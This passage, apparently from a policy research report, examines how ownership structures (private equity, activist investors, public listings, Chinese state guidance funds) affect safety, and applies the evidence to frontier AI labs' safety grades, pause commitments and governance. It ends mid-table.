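The profit motive alone doesn't explain the deaths, because the researchers could compare private equity with other for-profit owners, as Tradeoffs' *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality* (2021) pointed out. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards both fell. In an early version of the study, interest payments rose by about 325% and lease payments by 75%, while cash on hand fell by 38%, according to the Private Equity Stakeholder Project, which campaigns on the industry's effects. Nursing homes typically make a profit of only 1–2%, according to Quartz's *Nursing homes owned by private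 equity have higher death rates*, so a home with $10 million of revenue has perhaps $200,000 to spare for higher interest and rent before it has to cut something.

Hospitals show a similar pattern. A review by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2026) cites research that found private equity ownership raised patient complications by 25% and reduced staff by 11.6%.

### Pollution after a change in liability

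The Supreme Court's ruling in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998) gave researchers a chance to measure how limited liability affects pollution. The case concerned who pays to clean up a toxic site when the subsidiary that polluted it can't. Courts in some parts of the country had been holding parent companies responsible fairly readily, and the ruling stopped them. Parent companies elsewhere already had strong protection, so plants there could serve as a comparison.

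Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, followed the plants of 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. Where a court ruling gave parents protection from liability, plants released 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground than comparison plants. The protected parents' plants made about 15–17% fewer changes to their production processes to prevent pollution, and they didn't produce more goods. The increase in pollution came mainly from subsidiaries that were slow to pay their bills and from parents close to financial distress. Plants with no parent company, which the ruling didn't affect, showed no increase.

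The figure for pollution has a serious problem. About 85% of the records show no ground pollution, and zero has no logarithm, so Akey and Appel analysed the logarithm of one plus the pounds released. Suppose one plant goes from releasing nothing to releasing 10 pounds, while another cuts its releases from 100,000 pounds to 50,000. Total pollution almost halves, but the average logarithm rises, because it goes up by 2.4 at the first plant and down by only 0.7 at the second.

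Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022), in *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance*, reran one of the main tests on the same data with Poisson regression, which can handle zeros without this trick. They estimated that pollution fell by about 5%, with a margin of error from a 27% fall to a 25% rise. The ruling may therefore have increased pollution by as much as Akey and Appel thought, or not at all. The criticism doesn't affect the finding about prevention, which depends only on whether a plant made a change. There is decent evidence that companies took less care once somebody else would pay, but not that they released more waste in total.

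### Fewer injuries after buyouts

Two of those critics had already studied private equity and found a much more favourable result. In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (2020), Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw looked at companies that private equity firms took off the stock market between 1997 and 2007. They matched each workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry and compared the four years before the buyout with the four years after. Annual injuries fell by 0.74 to 1.00 per 100 workers relative to the matched workplaces, or 11–15%. The average workplace in the study had 448 employees and about 30 injuries a year, so the reduction was about three or four injuries a year.

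The chance that a surprise government inspection uncovered a serious violation also fell by 22–29% after the buyouts, which suggests that companies weren't simply reporting fewer injuries. The main weakness of this evidence is that private equity firms may choose companies that were about to improve anyway, although injury trends at the acquired companies and the comparison companies looked similar before the buyouts.

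Part of the explanation may be that buyouts free companies from stock market pressure. Injuries fell more at companies that many analysts had followed or whose investors had traded often, and did not clearly fall after buyouts of companies that were already private. A former private equity executive told the researchers that owners sometimes planned for lower earnings in the first two years, and that "you don't have that luxury in a public environment". Cohn and colleagues call this explanation speculative. Executives also described closer monitoring of daily operations, which could have prevented accidents by itself.

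Buyouts can still hurt workers in other ways. *Private Equity Buyouts and Employee Health*, which followed 56,000 Dutch employees, found that they lost income and jobs, but it found no evidence of damage to their health.

Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) examined the opposite change, from private to public ownership. Bernstein compared companies that listed with companies that filed to list and then withdrew. To separate the effect of listing from companies' reasons for choosing it, he used swings in the Nasdaq during the sale period, which influenced whether companies went ahead. After listing, the quality of companies' own inventions fell and skilled inventors left, though the companies also hired new people and bought inventions from others. The study measured patents and did not look at safety, but if the same thing happened at a newly listed AI lab, the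 people leaving could include its safety researchers.

### Investors who own only part of a company

Activist hedge funds buy a minority stake in a company and press its managers to change the business. *Environmental Externalities of Activism* (Akey and Appel, 2020) studied 218 of these campaigns, at companies with 1,333 polluting plants. Emissions of a given chemical fell by about 17% at the targeted plants compared with plants that no activist targeted, mostly because they produced about 10% less. The targeted plants did no more to prevent pollution than before.

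The researchers say their results are correlations, since activists choose their targets. Baker (2021), in *The Effects of Hedge Fund Activism*, accounted for that choice and found lower investment and fewer jobs but no improvement in companies' operating performance. This fits the idea that activists make companies smaller. Chu and Zhao found that emissions fell by more than 40% across a company but only 20% at individual plants, according to Institutional Investor's *Are Hedge Funds Good at Being Green*. So some companies had probably closed or sold their dirtiest plants, and the sold plants may still be polluting. Unlike Akey and Appel, Chu and Zhao also found more investment in green technology.

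Companies seem to respond differently to investors who specifically ask for less pollution. *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing* (2026) found that targeted companies spent more on preventing emissions and air quality near their plants improved. Closures and lower production didn't explain the change. The spending hurt the companies' financial performance, so this is some of the best evidence that shareholders can make a company accept a cost to reduce harm to others. As with the hedge funds, the investors chose which companies to target.

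Private persuasion can work too. *Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015) uses one large investor's records of its talks with American companies from 1999 to 2009. The investor held 2,152 sets of talks with 613 companies (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Active Ownership*, 2015), and more than half of the talks were about environmental or social issues. Share prices did 2.3% better than expected in the year after talks began (quoted in Yeoh, *Active Ownership Academic Study*, 2017). The gains followed successful talks, and unsuccessful ones had no effect on share prices. Talks were more likely to succeed when the company cared about its reputation and could afford to change, and when investors worked together.

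The main weakness is that the records come from a single investor, which may have concentrated on requests that would pay off anyway. The study also measured returns and governance rather than injuries or emissions. It shows that asking for responsible behaviour needn't cost shareholders money, but a lab that delays a valuable model for three months does lose money, so the pollution study is the closer comparison.

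### Why investors help in some cases and harm in others

The next table compares four of the cases.

| Case | Who pays for the harm | Pressure on managers | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing homes after buyouts | Mostly patients | More debt, thin profits | More deaths |
| Subsidiaries after *Bestfoods* | Outsiders, if the subsidiary is insolvent | Strongest near insolvency | Less prevention |
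| Companies that just meet forecasts | Workers and the company | Earnings target | More injuries |
| Public companies after buyouts | Workers and the company | More debt, but no public forecasts | Fewer injuries |

Whether investors improve safety seems to depend a great deal on who pays when someone is harmed. When a worker is injured, the employer loses working time and pays for insurance, fines and perhaps a lawsuit, so an owner can make money by preventing injuries. Cohn and colleagues found that companies owned by private equity firms were more likely to return to the stock market, usually the most profitable way for the firm to sell, if their injury rates had fallen further. A nursing home loses much less money when a patient dies. Constantine Yannelis, who has studied nursing homes, told Quartz that they had little incentive to improve care or even keep patients alive.

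It also matters whether customers can judge what they are buying. A frail patient can't easily compare nurse staffing at two nursing homes, and may be unable to move. Restaurant customers can go elsewhere, and Cohn and colleagues cite research showing that restaurants' health ratings improved after private equity buyouts.

But the injury studies reach opposite results even though they involve the same payers and the same kind of harm. The most likely reason is that managers had different amounts of time to show a profit. Debt can shorten that time as much as a forecast can. Injuries fell less after buyouts with more borrowing, although this estimate is imprecise because the researchers knew the debt of only some companies.

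The role of regulation is harder to judge, because none of these studies compares strict regulators with lenient ones. Deaths rose in nursing homes even though the homes have inspectors and care standards. In the *Bestfoods* study, ground pollution appeared to rise, but air and water pollution, which the cleanup law hardly affected, didn't change significantly. This suggests that companies respond to specific rules that cost them money, and that a general duty to be careful may do little.

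### Which results apply to a frontier lab

A frontier lab resembles a restaurant in that its customers notice ordinary faults, such as errors in the code a model writes. For catastrophic risks it is more like a nursing home, because customers can't tell whether the lab rushed a test of whether its model could help someone build biological weapons.

No lab could pay for a disaster that costs trillions. Every frontier lab, even one with plenty of cash, is therefore a little like the insolvent subsidiaries in the *Bestfoods* study. The study's evidence suggests that such a lab would do less to prevent disasters.

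Labs carry less debt than a company typically does after a buyout, but their computing contracts can have a similar effect. Anthropic must pay for the capacity it has ordered even if its revenue falls short, much as a nursing home must pay its rent. Anthropic's cash protects it for now, but a lab in Tarn's position would have to cut other spending.

Regulators give AI labs less reason to be careful than they give factories. OSHA can fine a factory for a violation its inspectors find on a surprise visit, even if no one has been hurt. American agencies don't routinely inspect AI labs without warning, and a lab that cuts its testing short may never have to tell anyone.

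The finding about forecasts probably applies best to AI labs. Anthropic, like Alphabet, now has public shareholders who will compare its revenue with forecasts. If a quarter looked weak, launching a model two weeks early would be an obvious way to improve it. Founder control might not prevent this, since it didn't stop Pichai from promising analysts faster releases. Researchers could check whether labs release more models, or publish thinner safety reports, near the end of a quarter.

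The finding that injuries fell after buyouts applies less well to AI labs, because the buyout owners had full control, watched operations closely and profited from fewer accidents. Outside investors in frontier labs have none of that control. The finding gives some support to founders who say that freedom from the stock market lets them be more careful. But private equity firms also supervise the managers of the companies they own, and founders who hold a majority of votes have little such supervision.

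Investors' objections to Meta's AI spending are a closer parallel to hedge fund activism. If Meta cut its spending in response, it might become less dangerous only by building less, just as the plants targeted by hedge funds polluted less by producing less. A rival might then buy the computing power instead.

The success of environmental investors is encouraging for universal owners because it shows that companies sometimes do what such investors ask even when it is expensive. However, compliance with an emissions request is easy to check against plant records, whereas investors can't see most of a lab's safety work.

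### Disasters that are too rare to count

All of these results concern harms that happen often. An average workplace has 30 injuries a year, so managers soon learn whether a change is working, and researchers can detect a difference of three or four injuries. AI catastrophes are not frequent enough for anyone to learn about them this way.

Suppose careful labs have a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and investor pressure doubles it to 2%. Five careful labs would together have a 61% chance of going ten years without a disaster, and five labs under pressure would have a 36% chance. A clean record would therefore be weak evidence of whether the labs were under pressure. To detect the difference by the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need about 2,300 years of data on each kind of lab, which would take 460 years with five labs of each kind.

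Investors have the same problem. In the buyout study, injuries began to fall in the second year, early enough for the owner to benefit before selling. But an investor who holds an AI lab for five years, with a 1% annual risk of disaster, has a 95% chance of selling before one happens. Investors who cut spending on prevention will therefore usually seem to have saved money that would have been wasted.

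Companies that are good at preventing small harms may still neglect large ones. Cohn and colleagues describe the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, which killed 15 workers and injured 180. Managers under pressure to cut costs had removed the replacement of a pressure valve from draft budgets in each of the two previous years, and investigators concluded that the valve's failure contributed to the accident. Postponing a replacement doesn't affect injury records until the valve fails. An AI lab could likewise reduce the everyday errors its customers complain about while postponing tests for dangers no customer has seen.

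## Comparing the safety conduct of labs with different owners

AI disasters are too rare to use for comparing labs, but outsiders can observe many smaller choices, such as what labs publish, how they test and what they promise. If structures meant to protect a lab's mission work, Anthropic and OpenAI should be more careful in these choices than Google DeepMind and Meta, which have no such structure.

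Elon Musk started the fifth lab, xAI, in Nevada in March 2023 and made it a benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC, a month later. Fan and Nguyen grouped it with OpenAI and Anthropic as a company whose structure reflected concern about safety. But xAI ended its benefit status in May 2024 without announcing it, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which cited CNBC. It still called itself a benefit corporation in court for another year. In February 2026, Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI for about $250 billion in shares, and SpaceX went public that summer. None of these accounts mentions investors asking xAI to drop its benefit status.

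### The AI Now study

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a study for the AI Now Institute, Queen's University law professor Lévesque (2026) compared the missions of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with their conduct. The three companies have different legal forms, and OpenAI has been a nonprofit, a capped-profit company and a public benefit corporation, so Lévesque could compare structures both between companies and over time.

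Lévesque found that all three companies started from the idea that AI matters too much to leave to commercial incentives, but that they "ultimately move to the beat of the market". Lévesque concludes that the companies put their financial interests first when these conflict with their missions. The proposed reason is that AI is so expensive that labs have to keep raising money. Anthropic, for example, made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

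In *Coming Soon* (2026), which announced the study, Lévesque wrote that these structures "cannot withstand financial pressure" and that stock market listings make the pressure worse. Listings also give outsiders new ways to hold labs to their missions, through shareholder activism and the stricter disclosure that securities law requires.

The need for money explains OpenAI's history well but not Google's, since Google rushed out Bard in 2023 when it had tens of billions of dollars to spare. Competition for customers affects all three companies and would explain their similar behaviour at least as well.

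The conclusion that financial interests always determine labs' safety decisions is also too strong. In spring 2026 Anthropic held back a model called Mythos, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws for as little as $50 a run. The company also refused the Pentagon's terms, even though it risked losing business customers. A defender of Lévesque could reply that both decisions served Anthropic's long-term financial interests, because a reputation for caution is valuable to the company. That may be true, but by that reasoning almost any safety decision would count as commercial, and no evidence could disprove the conclusion.

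### Safety grades

The best-known scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies from public documents and a survey up to 3 June 2026. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew about, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

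The next table includes scores from the previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in December 2025. The last column is the institute's count of research publications that could help prevent large-scale harm.

| Lab | Type of owner | December 2025 | July 2026 | Safety publications, 2023 to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust | 2.67 | 2.66 | 46 |
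| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit | 2.31 | 2.28 | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | Ordinary company | 2.08 | 2.01 | 40 |
| Meta | Ordinary company | 1.10 | 1.32 | 9 |
| xAI | Ordinary company | 1.17 | 0.65 | 0 |

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two labs with mission-protecting structures, have the highest and second-highest scores, but Anthropic's 2.66 is only a C+. Google DeepMind's score is much closer to OpenAI's than to Meta's, and it has published more safety research than OpenAI. All three labs got a C+ for risk assessment, which covers the tests labs carry out.

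Part of Anthropic's lead is circular, because one indicator scores whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. The summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* explicitly credited Anthropic for being a public benefit corporation. Another ten indicators concern information sharing, including whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Averaging the letter grades for the four areas other than governance and information sharing gives Anthropic 2.3, OpenAI 2.0, Google DeepMind 1.8, Meta 0.9 and xAI 0.4. The order doesn't change, but the gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind shrinks from 0.6 to 0.4.

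SpaceX's purchase of xAI between the two editions may not explain xAI's lower score, because other things also changed. For the first time, xAI did not return the survey, and the institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use. Reviewers also criticised xAI over reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of children. The effect of xAI's loss of benefit status can't be seen in the index, whose first edition came out after May 2024.

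The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and can't easily tell a lab with poor safety practices from one that discloses little. The index takes its indicators for safety policies from a scorecard by the nonprofit SaferAI, and much of its list of research from another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, so other scorecards are only a limited check on it.

Written policies are easier to compare, and they differ less than the grades do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that all five labs had set capability thresholds, meaning abilities that would require stronger safeguards if a model acquired them.

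### Promises to pause

The labs have disagreed more about what to do when a model crosses a threshold than about the thresholds themselves. According to the Future of Life Institute, four of them once promised to stop in some circumstances, and all four have since weakened that promise.

| Lab | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause whenever its safety measures can't keep up with its models (2023) | Delay as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead (2026) |
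| OpenAI | Release only models whose risk is "medium" or lower after safeguards | Halt work on a model with critical abilities until it has specified safeguards, but possibly relax requirements if a rival releases a risky system (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Put release or development on hold (2024) | No promise to pause |
| Meta | Stop development at the critical level | "Develop with Mitigations" (2026) |

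xAI's policy of August 2025 contains a strong promise, to "fully shut down the relevant system" if necessary. But xAI hasn't said who would make that decision, and the institute calls its thresholds effectively non-binding.

When Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, it argued that the risk of catastrophe depends on what several developers do, and that strict precautions by one company could be counterproductive if others didn't follow. A careful lab that stopped would leave the most advanced models to its less careful rivals. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* called this a trap, in which everyone believes the risk is real but nobody believes they can stop alone.

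Some of the institute's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They argued that if each lab's precautions depend on its rivals', standards can fall at every lab without any of them breaking a commitment.

At most one lab can have a significant lead, so if every lab adopted Anthropic's new condition, the rule would restrain at most one of them. In a close race it would restrain none, and Anthropic may already be in one. Mowshowitz thinks its models did poorly compared with OpenAI's in the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic's leaders agree, the promise to delay may no longer apply.

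In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but neither offered to go first. According to the Future of Life Institute, each said that well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, would have to stop at the same time under terms that others could verify.

### Rivals or investors

The companies' stated reasons concern their rivals. OpenAI's April 2025 clause applies if "another frontier AI developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". SoftBank was due to start paying for its OpenAI shares that month, but its published conditions didn't cover testing.

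Anthropic had revised its policy by April 2026. Investors were competing to fund it at the time, so none was in a good position to demand the change. However, Anthropic was planning to go public, and a promise to stop even if other labs did not would have worried potential shareholders.

Google DeepMind and Meta, which could draw on their companies' large profits, dropped their promises to pause, while OpenAI and Anthropic, which needed investors' money more, kept conditional ones. If that need had caused these retreats, OpenAI and Anthropic should have retreated furthest, so this is modest evidence against investors as the main cause. It also suggests that mission-protecting structures, or the people who chose them, may have preserved part of the commitments at OpenAI and Anthropic.

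There are two reasons to be cautious when comparing labs by owner. First, a lab's leaders would find it more respectable to blame a reckless competitor than their own shareholders. Investors also care about who is ahead, so pressure from rivals can reach a lab through them. Second, safety promises became more expensive to keep as models improved. In 2023 a promise to pause cost Anthropic almost nothing because no model was near the more dangerous thresholds. By 2026 keeping it could have meant giving up billions of dollars of revenue, whoever owned the company.

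Between 2024 and 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped earlier bans on military use, despite having different owners. Anthropic kept limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, while xAI promised to serve the military "without ideological constraints".

### Staff who left or spoke out

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In a public post, Coxon accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns*). Coxon also said the two companies were concentrating on beating each other (PBS, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). This complaint about rivalry is more informative than most because Coxon worked at both labs.

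Coxon left two months before any of the Anthropic shares in the pay package would have vested, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that this removed any reason to talk up the company's value. Giving up the shares is good evidence that Coxon was sincere, but the accusation could still be wrong. Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon offered no emails, screenshots or specific cases of leaders ignoring a warning. Without those, the resignation is little help in judging whether investors influenced any particular decision.

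The Anthropic employees who replied did not dispute the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger believed the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who works on supervising advanced models, said that more senior employees were generally more worried (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)). Both were giving personal views. Dario Amodei defended the company's strategy in an essay the same month, arguing that building AI too fast was reckless but that not building it could leave it to authoritarian governments.

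Two months earlier, more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. Anthropic's founders control most shareholder votes, so their signatures suggest that they, too, see rivals as the main obstacle to slowing down.

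In response to Coxon's resignation, Azeem Azhar, who invests in AI and writes about it, said that Anthropic's prospectus should include the risk, according to SiliconANGLE. The prospectus did include it, though Anthropic may have planned to do so anyway.

Counting resignations would be a poor way to compare labs. Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in 2024, so its former staff can criticise it freely. A former Facebook policy director faces a $50,000 penalty each time she disparages Meta. Anthropic also hires many people because they worry about AI, who may be quicker to resign over safety than engineers elsewhere.

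### What five labs can show

Even if the two labs with mission-protecting structures ranked above the other three on safety, this would be weak evidence that structure matters. There are ten possible pairs among five labs, so random rankings would put those two on top one time in ten.

The rankings partly reflect the labs' founders, who also chose their legal structures. People who worry about AI are more likely both to create a trust and to fund safety research, so Anthropic might have behaved much the same as an ordinary company under the same founders. Musk's decision to end xAI's benefit-corporation status shows that such a structure may add little when the person in charge no longer wants it.

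Labs with similar structures can also behave differently. Anthropic and OpenAI both have structures meant to protect their missions, but Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's law on frontier AI safety, while OpenAI opposed it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers rated Anthropic's engagement with policy as generally positive, and described OpenAI and Google DeepMind as more hostile to safety regulation. Leaders' views and commercial strategies seem to explain the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI better than legal form does.

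Internal decisions are harder to compare. An internal group at OpenAI advises on whether a model is safe enough to release, but Sam Altman or a designated alternative decides, and the nonprofit's safety committee can intervene, according to Stokel-Walker. At Google DeepMind, it isn't clear who could stop a release that its executives wanted. OpenAI has a formal check that Google DeepMind apparently lacks, but outsiders can't tell how often the committee has intervened. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it has to publish so little.

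### Anthropic before and after its listing

Anthropic's listing offers a better comparison because its ownership changed while its founders stayed. OpenAI can serve as the comparison group, since it faces many of the same rivals and doesn't expect to list before 2027. Researchers could track how much time each lab gives outside testers before a release, how detailed its safety reports are and how often it weakens its policies. If Anthropic's record worsened after November 2026 and OpenAI's didn't, public shareholders would be a plausible cause.

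The comparison would have to start well before November, because OpenAI and Anthropic both filed preliminary papers for a listing around June 2026 and so had reasons to please future public shareholders months before Anthropic had any. New state laws should affect both labs, which makes OpenAI a more useful comparison, but a rival's breakthrough could affect one lab more than the other.

Employees' behaviour may change too. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over delaying a model. NPR reports that all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders could together dissolve the trust. An attempt to dissolve it during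 a safety dispute would be much clearer evidence of financial pressure than a slightly shorter safety report.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its models were safe, and would not give in to business pressure. Outsiders can check the company's conduct against this promise, which goes further than its written policy and its prospectus. Both documents make slowing down depend on other labs.

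Investors' influence on Anthropic would be easiest to judge if one of its models failed a safety test while the company was behind and its rivals were still releasing models. If Anthropic delayed that model for months and accepted a lower share price, it would be doing something its written policy doesn't require and its shareholders might dislike. A quick release would reveal less, because competition, investor pressure or the founders' overconfidence could each explain it.

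## State funds and platform companies as investors in Chinese AI labs

City governments own shares in at least one of China's leading AI labs, an arrangement with no real counterpart in the American cases. They usually invest through government guidance funds, which are state-backed funds that steer capital toward policy goals, often through private managers. The other main investors are large technology companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

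### How a guidance fund works

In an invented example, a city puts RMB 300 million from its budget into a new fund and hires a private firm to manage it. The manager raises another RMB 700 million from companies, banks and wealthy individuals. In return for the public money, the manager promises to invest at least RMB 450 million, or 1.5 times the city's contribution, in local businesses.

The manager then offers a Beijing AI lab RMB 200 million. The lab opens a subsidiary in the city and hires people there, so the investment counts toward the RMB 450 million. The contract includes a buyback clause. If the lab hasn't listed on a stock exchange within five years, it has to buy back the fund's shares at the original price plus 8% a year, or about RMB 294 million.

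As the fifth year approaches, the lab needs growing sales and impressive models to list successfully, and a long delay to a release would put both at risk. The clause can therefore discourage lengthy safety testing, even though nobody in this example has asked the lab to skip a test. SoftBank's deadline for OpenAI works in much the same way.

These funds had a combined target size of RMB 12.19 trillion (about $1.7 trillion) by 2023, according to 杨 (2025) in *2025年国办1号文聚焦政府投资基金 擘画行业高质量发展蓝图*. Targets overstate what the funds can spend, though. The same article cites a figure of about RMB 4.5 trillion under management in June 2024, and Wei, Ang and Jia (2023), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*, found that only about a quarter of the funds had reached their target size by 2021. Private managers would still find it hard to do without the state, because investors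 wholly or partly owned by it supplied more than 80% of the money committed to Chinese private equity and venture capital in the first half of 2024.

### New rules since 2025

Local governments had been using the funds to lure companies away from one another. In January 2025 the General Office of the State Council (2025), which serves China's cabinet, told them not to set up funds for that purpose and encouraged them to reduce or drop local-investment requirements. It also told officials to tolerate normal losses and not to judge a fund on a single project or year. Government departments may appoint observers to the funds, and counties need approval from a higher level of government to start a fund.

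Trial measures, *关于加强政府投资基金布局规划和投向指导的工作办法（试行）* (2026), require each government fund to name the industries it will invest in, and national policy must encourage those industries. In June 2026 the State Council's office barred counties, in principle, from setting up new funds. *从扩规模到提质量* (王, 2026) reports that it also ordered a crackdown on debt disguised as equity. An investment with a guaranteed buyback at a fixed return is close to a loan, so the crackdown could make such guarantees rarer. A buyback clause that applies only if a listing fails is harder to classify as debt or equity.

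Cities can follow the new rules and still reward local investment. In May 2025, Xiamen's government set out plans for a RMB 5 billion fund for AI and other new industries (厦门市人民政府办公厅, *厦门市运用政府投资基金赋能产业链发展的若干措施*, 2025). The city ranks the firms that manage its money partly on the projects they bring to Xiamen. Because the ranking largely decides which firms get more money to manage, they have a strong reason to invest locally even without a fixed quota.

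The central government's own fund, the national venture capital guidance fund, began in December 2025 and doesn't require local investment, according to Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025). It puts money into three regional funds, which invest in smaller sub-funds and directly in companies. The national fund started with RMB 100 billion of government money, aims to reach RMB 1 trillion with money from other investors, and will spend ten years investing and ten years selling its investments, according to Zhu's *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology* (2025). The finance ministry will judge it on policy results and compliance instead of short-term profit.

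The state venture fund's twenty-year life is about twice that of a normal venture fund, so it can wait for a lab to finish its tests. But it probably won't own much of a frontier lab. Its sub-funds must average no more than RMB 1 billion and put at least 70% of their money into young companies, according to Ouyang (2025), in *State VC fund primed to back future sectors*. An entire RMB 1 billion sub-fund would have supplied less than 1% of the money DeepSeek raised in October 2026.

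### Whether private managers want government money

In *Investing with the Government* (2024), Emanuele Colonnelli, Bo Li and Ernest Liu tested whether private fund managers in China welcome government investors, who bring connections as well as money. They ran a field experiment with a company that provides services to the Chinese investment industry, surveying both the private firms that manage funds and the investors who supply the money. Together the respondents managed nearly $1 trillion.

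Each respondent rated profiles of invented partners, whose characteristics the researchers varied at random. Respondents knew the profiles were invented, but they also knew the researchers would use their ratings to match them with real partners, so they had a reason to answer honestly. Because the researchers assigned government ties at random, a difference in ratings between profiles with and without a tie shows the effect of the tie itself and not of other traits, such as government investors being larger.

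The average private manager preferred investors without government ties. The best-performing firms disliked government investors most, while government-owned managers did not dislike them. Further survey answers suggested that the main reason was political interference in investment decisions.

This is good evidence that private managers expect government investors to interfere, but it is weaker evidence about AI labs, because the respondents were choosing partners for a fund, not for a company that trains models. They also answered before the 2025 rules, which were partly meant to reduce interference. If the people who run AI labs feel the same way, the strongest labs would probably take government money only when they need it or when refusing would be unwise.

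### Zhipu's many government shareholders

Zhipu, a Beijing lab that grew out of Tsinghua University, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Its founders and the entities that hold shares for its staff vote together. After the listing, they owned about 30% of the company, much more than any other shareholder.

Several government funds owned smaller stakes. A fund belonging to Beijing's Daxing district, financed almost entirely by the district's guidance fund, held 1.1%. Funds controlled by governments in Hangzhou and Chengdu held 1.3% and 1.1%. A fund financed almost entirely by China's national social security fund held 1.5%, and an investment company belonging to Saudi Arabia's state oil producer held 1.1%. None of them could outvote the founders on its own.

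Zhipu has wholly owned subsidiaries in both Hangzhou and Chengdu. The two cities may have asked for local offices in return for their money, although Zhipu may have wanted offices in two big technology centres anyway.

Zhipu's investors had much more power before it listed. They approved its annual budget, which in principle let them influence spending on safety research. They also had the right to receive information, nominate directors and make Zhipu buy back their shares. They gave up the buyback right just before Zhipu first applied to list, in June 2025, but the right would have returned if the application had failed or Zhipu had not listed within 12 months.

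Early investors had put about $1.15 billion into Zhipu, whose total assets in mid-2025 were worth about $700 million. If the listing had failed and the investors had all demanded their money back, Zhipu couldn't have repaid them. It listed more than five months before the deadline, and the investors' special rights then ended.

Investors also seem to have rewarded Zhipu for releasing models. Its valuation rose from RMB 852 million in 2021 to RMB 24.4 billion in May 2025, and Zhipu attributed nearly every increase between funding rounds to new models or products. For one round, it also mentioned that its chatbot was among the first in China to complete government registration. A company explaining its valuation to future shareholders will naturally talk about its products, so this doesn't prove what earlier investors were thinking, but it does show that regulatory approval can be worth money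 to a Chinese lab.

The Daxing fund paid RMB 300 million (about $42 million) for its shares. In July 2026, Zhipu offered new shares at HK$1,588 or more each, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI launches US$4 billion Hong Kong shares offering* (2026). At that price, the district's stake was worth about $1 billion. Zhipu's shares later fell sharply, but a local government with such a large holding has a strong interest in the share price, whatever its original policy goals.

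### MiniMax's founders and Alibaba

MiniMax, a Shanghai lab that also listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, gave its founders more protection. Each Class B share has ten votes and each Class A share has one. In December 2025 Alibaba owned 13.66% of the company but had 3.64% of the votes, according to Tiger Brokers' *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO*. If all of Alibaba's shares were Class A, these figures imply that the Class B holders had about 80% of the votes.

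Alibaba also had a seat on MiniMax's board, held by the head of its strategic investment department. Alibaba could therefore hear about launches early and argue against them, though it couldn't win a vote.

Hong Kong's exchange restricts founders' extra votes in ways that American exchanges don't. The extra votes end if a founder dies or leaves the board, and they don't count in certain decisions, such as choosing independent directors. On those decisions, Alibaba's 13.66% stake in MiniMax carried 13.66% of the votes. A founder who left MiniMax's board couldn't keep control the way Anthropic's founders can after giving away most of their shares.

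By June 2026, Alpha EXP Limited owned 19.96% of MiniMax through Class B shares, and MiniMax was preparing for a second listing in mainland China (Lei Diwang's *MiniMax receives IPO guidance* (2026)). Class B shares carry ten votes each, so Alpha EXP probably has more than half of all the votes.

### Moonshot and its platform investors

Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, got much of its early money from Alibaba, which said in 2024 that it had invested about $800 million for roughly 36% of the company. Tencent invested later that year. Alibaba's stake was larger than the 27% of OpenAI that Microsoft received in 2025, though later funding rounds will have diluted Alibaba's share.

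Tencent now owns shares in all four labs in the table below, so it should care less than most investors about which of them wins. That gives it some reason to want the labs to compete less intensely, though it also trains its own models. It has little power to bring this about, partly because its stakes in Zhipu and DeepSeek give it few votes or none.

| Lab | Value in June 2026 | Notable outside investors | Who has most control |
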